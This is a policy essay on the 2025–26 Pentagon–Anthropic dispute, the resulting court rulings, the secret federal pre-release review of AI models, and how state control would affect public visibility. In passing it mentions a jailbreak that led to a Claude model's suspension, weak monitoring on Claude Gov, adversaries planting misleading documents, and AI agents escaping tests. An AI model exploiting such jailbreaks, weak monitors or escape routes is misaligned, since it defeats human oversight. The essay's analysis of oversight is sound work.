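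The court order gives much more information about the models. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has weaker safeguards than the commercial version. The commercial Claude has a monitoring system that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov the system only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

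Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban.

Outsiders who know what a policy permits still don't know what the military did. An April court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) refers to "various military operations" since 2024. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Readers can't tell from either account whether Claude summarized reports, wrote code or helped choose targets.

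A whistleblower at Anthropic might not know either, because the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts. The people who do know work for the military or its contractors and are bound by classification rules.

### The negotiation

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave.

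Pentagon officials thought that the law, and not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later stated under oath that at a meeting in December Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask for one. It is easy to see why a military commander would reject that arrangement. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

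Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president direct companies to give priority to national defense. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that Claude is essential to it.

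Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some other agencies to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

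### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The laws were Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The courts considered much the same facts and reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
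| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 27, 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
| Finding on the motive | The government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Finding on skipped procedures | The errors mattered | The errors were harmless |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and permanently blocked it | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

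The difference in wording explains much of the split. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the appeals court did not dispute the California court's conclusion that Anthropic had no hostile intent. The majority held that FASCSA does not require hostile intent, and that it was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation and put lives at risk. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, too, required malice.

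The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms of use. If the California record describes the same two incidents, it makes both look less serious. In that record, the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

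The two courts also disagreed about motive. The appeals court found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That finding is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's four-page risk assessment, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. But officials who want to punish a company may also have a real security concern about it.

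The government's description of that concern changed during the case. On March 17 Michael warned in a sworn statement that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, though deployed models don't change and Anthropic can't access them. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that warning and discussed only the danger that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

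The narrower worry is more reasonable, because a test before deployment might miss a hidden flaw in a new model. But it applies to every AI supplier. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its argument against Anthropic in particular rested on trust. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court nevertheless considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates.

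On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

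For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials had nearly finished moving classified work to other suppliers. When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities." His answer did not rule out other uses, and he had said in May that the government was handling Mythos separately.

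### What the quarrel brought out

The public knew about the July 2025 award before the lawsuit, and the press reported the main disagreement during the talks. The lawsuit added the details of Claude Gov's monitoring, the emails between Amodei and Michael, and the Pentagon's internal reasons for the designation. It also revealed that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the two disputed bans were in force.

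The government also accidentally disclosed a partial list of Anthropic's government customers when it had to produce agencies' internal messages to show how they had responded to Trump's order. A researcher could have spent years trying to assemble the same list from information requests. In the messages, a State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

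Some of these facts are more reliable than others. The California court decided the case without a trial, on undisputed facts, many of which come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The evidence that Anthropic can't reach deployed models is strong, because the government had a strong reason to contest it but abandoned its claim. The company's statement that government customers had praised Claude's performance deserves less weight, because the government had less to gain from contesting it and unhappy customers may not have complained to Anthropic.

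Even Anthropic had to sue before it saw the government's reasoning. Its appeal (Anthropic, 2026) lists the written determination as dated March 3 but received on March 19, ten days after the company filed the lawsuits. The government might also have been able to keep the dispute out of court, because a provision quoted in a Lawfare article bars judicial review of certain actions when the government restricts disclosure of its determination. The article argues that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, but a smaller company might not have had the money to test them.

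### Contracts without a quarrel

Much less is known about the contracts of companies that didn't fall out with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It has since published a summary of the deal's limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its AI for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions.

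The first two limits sound almost identical to the ones the Pentagon wouldn't accept from Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon may have changed its position, or OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound. For example, a clause that forbids only surveillance that is already illegal would be compatible with "any lawful use". Outsiders would need the wording of the contract, not a company's summary, to tell. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work Anthropic was losing.

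The court order in the Anthropic case lets readers check a public statement about the company's terms. Michael said on CNBC that those terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The order shows that only two restrictions were in dispute by the end of the negotiations. Neither is as broad as what he described, though he may have had earlier terms in mind. Readers can't check statements about Google's or xAI's work for the Pentagon in the same way unless they can see the terms of those agreements.

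Future disagreements may also be harder to see. If the California court is right that the government punished Anthropic for taking its complaint to the public, other companies have a reason to complain quietly. If the appeals court is right that refusing a contract term was enough to lose the Pentagon's business, those companies have a reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon asks for. In a brief to the California court, trade groups for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment.

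### Secrecy and Congress

The government has good reasons to hide some of this information. An enemy who knew which model a military unit relied on could study the commercial version for weaknesses, or plant documents designed to mislead the model. Details of how a model helps plan operations could reveal the plans. Keeping prices confidential also protects suppliers, who might otherwise offer the government worse terms.

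These arguments are weaker for general rules of use. A clause that forbids mass surveillance of Americans doesn't reveal a unit's location or next move to an enemy. Officials and Anthropic argued publicly about such clauses for weeks. The Pentagon could publish the rules for each AI supplier and still classify the operations.

Congress can see more than the public. Members of the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees can read classified budget documents, question officials in closed sessions, demand contracts and refuse to fund a program. They could ask how the Pentagon used Claude in Iran and compare the answer with the usage policy. They usually couldn't tell voters what they learned, but a member who found a serious problem could press for a change in the law or an unclassified report.

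Congressional committees rely on officials to tell them when there is something to ask about, and they still have to ask the right questions. Section 3252 required Hegseth to notify Congress of the designation and explain the basis for it, including why milder measures wouldn't work. His letters to the committees didn't describe any milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and Congress didn't ask for more information.

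## What government control or nationalization would do to outside visibility

Until 2026 the federal government dealt with frontier AI companies mainly as a customer. Since June it has also arranged to review models before release, ordered Anthropic to cut off some of its users, and put the country's intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. With more state control, officials would probably see more of what happens inside the companies. The public could see more or less, depending on the form of control and especially on how much of the work the government classifies.

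Three kinds of evidence help with this forecast. Legal analysis shows what current law allows officials to do, but not whether they will do it or whether a company will resist. Historical cases show how secrecy rules affected physicists, inventors and mathematicians, none of whom sold a product to millions of people. The early AI cases are the most relevant, but there are only a handful, all from one administration, and much of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous sources. This evidence is good enough to predict which kinds of information would disappear first, but not how far the government will go.

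### Six degrees of control

Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the state gains increasing control through contracts, orders, reviews or shareholdings, but not full ownership. The mildest step is a voluntary review, in which a company lets officials test a model before release. The government can also classify the threshold that decides which models need a review, issue binding orders, buy shares, or take over a company completely. At the most extreme, it could merge the leading companies' work into a single state project, as it did with nuclear weapons research in the Second World War.

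These steps can overlap, and the current review already combines the first two. The table gives the likely effect of each step on the evidence outsiders use. The lower rows are more speculative.

| Degree of control | Company documents | Outside evaluations | Leaks | Incident reports | Contract records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | Little change | Officials test more models but may publish less | Little change | No change unless companies agree to one | Little change, since the government buys nothing |
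| Classified threshold | System cards omit the government's scores, and perhaps the reason for a delay | Only testers with clearance see full results | Revealing a score can be a crime | Reports that would expose a classified weakness stay secret | Little change |
| Binding orders | Companies can explain an order unless it forbids them to | Officials can decide who gets access | Staff and customers who lose access have a reason to talk | A law could require them | Lawsuits may bring out letters and emails |
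| Shareholding | Reports to investors continue | Little change | Little change | The state loses money when bad news comes out | The terms of the purchase may become public |
| Ownership | Public-records law may apply, but reports to investors may end | Inspectors general and congressional auditors gain access | Staff may gain legal protection, except for classified material | Inspectors and Congress receive them, and the public may too | Budgets and supplier contracts become public, except classified ones |
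| Single state project | Few or none | Cleared officials only | Rare, with prison as a possible penalty | Secret channels only | Budget totals at most |

A single state project would also end the testing that rivals and customers do today. If one secret program had the only frontier models, nobody outside it could run even a simple benchmark.

### Review before release

The current review system comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it,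 and can choose those partners with officials. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory license.

The 30 days come before the first partners get access, so officials could test a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale. This would help the government, but the public would benefit only if officials published something, and so far they have been moving toward publishing less.

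Officials finished the detailed terms, known as the framework, in early August. They planned to share them only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Even those companies had to work largely from memory, because nobody at the August meeting could scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters for outside visibility because the UK AI Security Institute has published findings about American models that their developers might not have volunteered.

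Leaks supply most of what the public knows about the terms. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. That leaves out most of the period of internal use, so officials could still miss a model that staff have used for months, or one that the company never plans to release.

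One leaked term might help with that blind spot. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", and detailed logs would record who used them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the government would have a record of some internal use for the first time, although it would cover only 30 days and only officials could see it. But the term might instead apply to government employees testing the model, since the June order calls for protection against insider risk.

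The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, even though officials completed it only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI, the government's own testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June order. If the report is accurate, a voluntary review has already deprived outsiders of one of their few independent sources of test results.

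### Which parts need to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep test questions, exact thresholds and some results secret. If the questions became public, they could end up in training data, and a model might score well because it had been trained on the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. Publishing some results would also help attackers.

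Officials could publish who decides, which types of risk they test for, how long a review takes and how a company can appeal, and still keep every test question secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, draws a comparison with Europe, where the AI Office can also demand access to a model and send in outside experts, but under powers published in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Tech Policy Press's *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that a threshold, classified or not, should be only a first screen, and that regulators also need incident reports and a way to detect significant changes to a model after training.

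Critics of the secrecy come from across American politics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects on commercial grounds that the big companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not.

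A second document from June affects government work more directly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defense and intelligence agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on or alter it without approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with limited exceptions. That gives suppliers another reason to avoid a public dispute like Anthropic's. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, though President Biden's memorandum on the same subject also had one.

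### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI reports that the company suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems.

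Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic disagreed with them about how serious it was. Amazon apparently reported the flaw, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article called the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic also made the motive hard to judge.

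The legal basis was weak. Under export-control rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export. But the Commerce Department has held that potential access is not a release, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the outputs a user might get from a model don't exist yet. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that Trump's own officials rescinded in May 2025.

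The suspension was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a later version, Fable 5.2, to everyone. The public could follow the episode because customers were using the product when it disappeared. If a similar letter covered an unreleased model, no customers would notice. Foreign employees would lose their access and everyone else at the company might carry on, so outsiders would have no routine way to learn of the order.

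Informal pressure leaves even less evidence than a letter. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the administration pressured OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to organizations the government had vetted, and that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed leaks of the plan. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that Congress hadn't authorized. That is probably right, but a court can act only if someone sues, and a company that agrees to a request has nothing to sue over. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only", which is accurate for at least Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

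Congress could replace this pressure with a law. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA their covered models before release, and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a review would last 30 days, extendable by 30, and that a company could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A law would at least give the public rules to read, but most of the evidence would go to one of the government's most secretive agencies.

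### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Officials and the companies met on December 3 to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and that by January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum standards for internal controls. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

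None of the announced milestones includes publishing the auditor's findings. Companies hire their own auditors, so outsiders may learn little more than that an audit took place. The accord could still help indirectly, because auditors and directors create records that a court or congressional committee can later demand.

On October 4 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton will now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the Justice Department created its own task force on November 5 to protect American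 AI from foreign states and criminals, and that it will work with Clayton's.

An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy has more grounds to withhold records than a commerce official with the same task would. Clayton's current office has a legal duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, which lets it refuse many requests for records. The policy won't necessarily be secret, though. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton also once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose main tool is disclosure.

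### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Other information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. The government reads the Act to mean that restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently, and stays secret until officials release it.

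In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, pieced together the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared to publish his article, a federal judge blocked it at the government's request. About six months later a local newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever decided whether the government could lawfully use the Atomic Energy Act to stop Morland from publishing.

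AI research resembles nuclear physics in that several groups can discover the same dangerous method independently. But Congress has passed no law that makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, and the First Amendment would make such a law hard to apply to publications. The government also controlled nuclear research from the start, whereas private companies built frontier AI and sell it widely.

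The case shouldn't reassure anyone about the blind spots in AI, though people who think secrets always come out sometimes take comfort in it. Morland could reconstruct the bomb's design because the laws of physics are the same for everyone, but nobody can work out from first principles when a company's staff first used a model or whether its agents escaped from a test. Those are facts about events, and outsiders can't learn them if the people who have the records can't release them.

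Nuclear secrecy also hid events that had little to do with bomb design. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic program injected plutonium into 18 patients, most of whom had not given meaningful consent. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments if releasing them might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A New Mexico newspaper identified some of the patients in 1993, and the Energy Department then opened many of its files.

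That history supports both sides of the argument about state control. Officials used classification to avoid embarrassment, and this worked for decades. But because the files belonged to the government, a later administration could order them opened and appoint a committee to search them. A private company facing the same scandal might have legally destroyed its files long before anyone asked to see them.

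### Secret patents

Since 1951 the patent office has had to show certain applications to defense agencies. If an agency believes that publication would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order. An inventor who then publishes or discusses the invention without permission may go to prison for up to two years. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. Inventors can claim compensation.

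In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had designed. He and his university complained publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months. An inventor with less support might have stayed silent, and outsiders would not have known that anything was being withheld.

Such orders fairly closely resemble soft nationalization, because the government controls who hears about the invention but doesn't own it. They would be a poor tool for frontier AI, though, because companies usually protect their best training methods as trade secrets, so the patent office never sees them. A pre-release review might bring those methods to officials' attention instead.

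Anyone can find out how many patent secrecy orders are in force (more than 5,000 in recent years), even though the subjects of most stay hidden. The government could publish similar figures for AI, such as how many models it reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long. An enemy would learn almost nothing from those figures, but if delays rose suddenly, Congress would know to investigate them.

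### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptography offers the best historical evidence about unreleased capabilities. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that presenting papers on encryption at an international conference might violate arms-export rules. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work anyway. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication, and it asked for changes to only a few.

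The NSA's arrangement with mathematicians looks much like the June order, since in both a secret agency reviews private work by consent. It suggests that such a review can run without silencing a field. But a mathematician could ignore the NSA with few consequences, while a company that sells to the government and needs to connect a data center to the power grid risks much more by refusing.

The same field shows how long a state can keep a lead. British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, in the early 1970s. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published the idea in 1976, and Britain revealed its work only in 1997. By 1974 researchers at IBM also knew of a powerful code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis. IBM kept it quiet after discussions with the NSA, and academics published the method around 1990.

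The known gaps between private and public AI models mostly last weeks or months, partly because companies want to sell what they build. An intelligence agency has no customers and gains most when nobody knows what it can do, so a state-run AI program might stay ahead of the public for years. Outsiders would also find it harder to catch up than the cryptographers did, because they would need billions of dollars of computers as well as a good idea. However, the two historical cases are famous because the leads lasted so long, and shorter leads attract less attention.

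In a recent reversal of the old roles, private companies told the NSA about weaknesses in encryption. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the statement didn't name the affected systems and that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Withholding the details makes sense until engineers can replace the weak systems, but the public has to trust an assessment that the companies involved helped to make.

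### When a leak becomes a crime

An employee who gives a reporter classified information risks prison as well as their job. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each offense, and courts have generally not let defendants argue that the public benefited from knowing. California's SB 53 could not protect the employee from federal prosecution.

A 1998 statute does give intelligence employees and contractors a private route to Congress. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, whose office now leads AI policy, didn't forward it on time. Congress saw the complaint only after its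 existence became public.

Suspending an employee's security clearance can also end their career without a formal dismissal, and courts rarely second-guess the decision. The law forbids agencies to suspend clearances as retaliation, but the executive branch handles most of the appeals itself.

The government's lifelong secrecy agreements are stronger than the exit agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without first submitting it for review. The government didn't claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it because he had broken his promise to submit it. OpenAI dropped its threat to employees' shares after bad press, but bad press can't cancel a federal secrecy agreement.

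Classification can also make leaks much less likely, by reducing the number of people who know about an incident and deterring those who do. To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 employees know about a dangerous incident and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling a reporter within a year. The probability that at least one does is about 99%. If security rules cut the group to 100, and the threat of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the probability falls to about 5%.

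Some people leak despite the risk of prison, as Edward Snowden did with NSA documents in 2013. Leaks from secret programs may become less frequent but larger, because someone taking that risk has a reason to bring proof. A reporter would be less likely to gather two dozen worried employees, as Mills did in November.

### The case for public laboratories

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think public ownership could make AI more open. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they propose splitting each company in two if it fails financially. A public laboratory under congressional oversight would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders expect the most important models to become open and transparent, because a public laboratory wouldn't have to protect its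 profits or its lead over a rival.

Part of their argument has solid legal support. The Freedom of Information Act's exemption for companies' secrets would not cover most of a public laboratory's own training records, though officials could still withhold drafts, legal advice and classified material. Congressional auditors and an inspector general could examine the laboratory without first negotiating a contract, and the laboratory could not drop them from an evaluation over results that looked bad.

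Public control alone doesn't guarantee these benefits. The government took legal control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected a request for some of their records because officials at the regulator had never read or used them. If the government bought an AI company and left it as a separate corporation, a court might treat its files the same way. Inspectors general can also lose their independence. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

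The national laboratories, which Schneier and Sanders take as their example, are also an ambiguous precedent for openness. They publish a great deal of astronomy and materials science, but they include Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons in secret. A frontier model can help with both medicine and hacking, so officials could argue for either openness or secrecy. Schneier and Sanders don't explain how Congress would keep the work open.

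Their proposal also depends on a market failure that hasn't happened. They wrote in August, and in November investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Buying such a company would be very expensive, and seizing it without fair compensation would violate the Constitution.

A partial stake is cheaper than full ownership. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favored buying stakes in AI companies, after the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Such stakes would add little outside visibility. Investors would see the main terms of the deal, and Intel published its agreement. But a government that owned 10% of Anthropic would lose about $200 billion if the shares became worthless, so officials would have a reason to hope that a damaging safety finding stayed private.

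### Control by small steps

Most state control will probably arrive gradually. According to the soft-nationalization thesis, Washington will add powers one at a time as security worries grow, including reviews, officials stationed at the companies, limits on customers and seats on company boards. It would take full ownership only as a last resort. The argument is that the companies are too valuable and too entangled with the economy to seize, that American officials believe in competition, and that a combination of smaller powers can usually achieve what the government wants.

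Events since June fit this thesis well. In six months the administration has set up a review, suspended a model, vetted another model's first customers, arranged outside audits and created a Force, yet it isn't publicly known to own any part of a frontier developer. The thesis is hard to test, though, because almost any new regulation could count as another step. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted instead in 2024 that the government would start its own superintelligence project by about 2027 or 2028. That could still happen after a serious attack or a Chinese breakthrough.

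Gradual government control carries its own risk to visibility because steps such as a classified test or a private phone call don't prompt public debate. A proposal to nationalize OpenAI, by contrast, would lead to hearings, lawsuits and months of argument, and Congress would have to decide what the new owner must publish. Under gradual control, what outsiders can see may already depend on a dozen separate decisions, several of them secret, by the time they ask about it.

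Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier have suggested a lighter alternative. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it as a voluntary agreement, made under powers the government already has, in which companies share models that have substantially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The institute warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions will become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. The suspension of Fable 5 makes that fear reasonable. But if officials can order CAISI to stop publishing, an agreement with CAISI is no more open than one with the NSA.

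Security is the usual reason for accepting less openness, and it is a serious one if foreign spies can copy a model's weights. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is already doing so. State protection might help, since the NSA knows far more about foreign spies than a company does. But a government could guard weights without hiding incidents from the public, and keeping the public uninformed doesn't necessarily stop spies. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from American voters and most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos.

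The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could write that distinction into law. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, short of the 290 and 67 needed to override a veto. He sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract enough Republicans to reach those numbers. Either measure would matter more if the government took greater control. To keep working when information is classified, a whistleblower law would have to let employees with clearances go directly to the committees, and an incident law would have to require a dated, unclassified summary.
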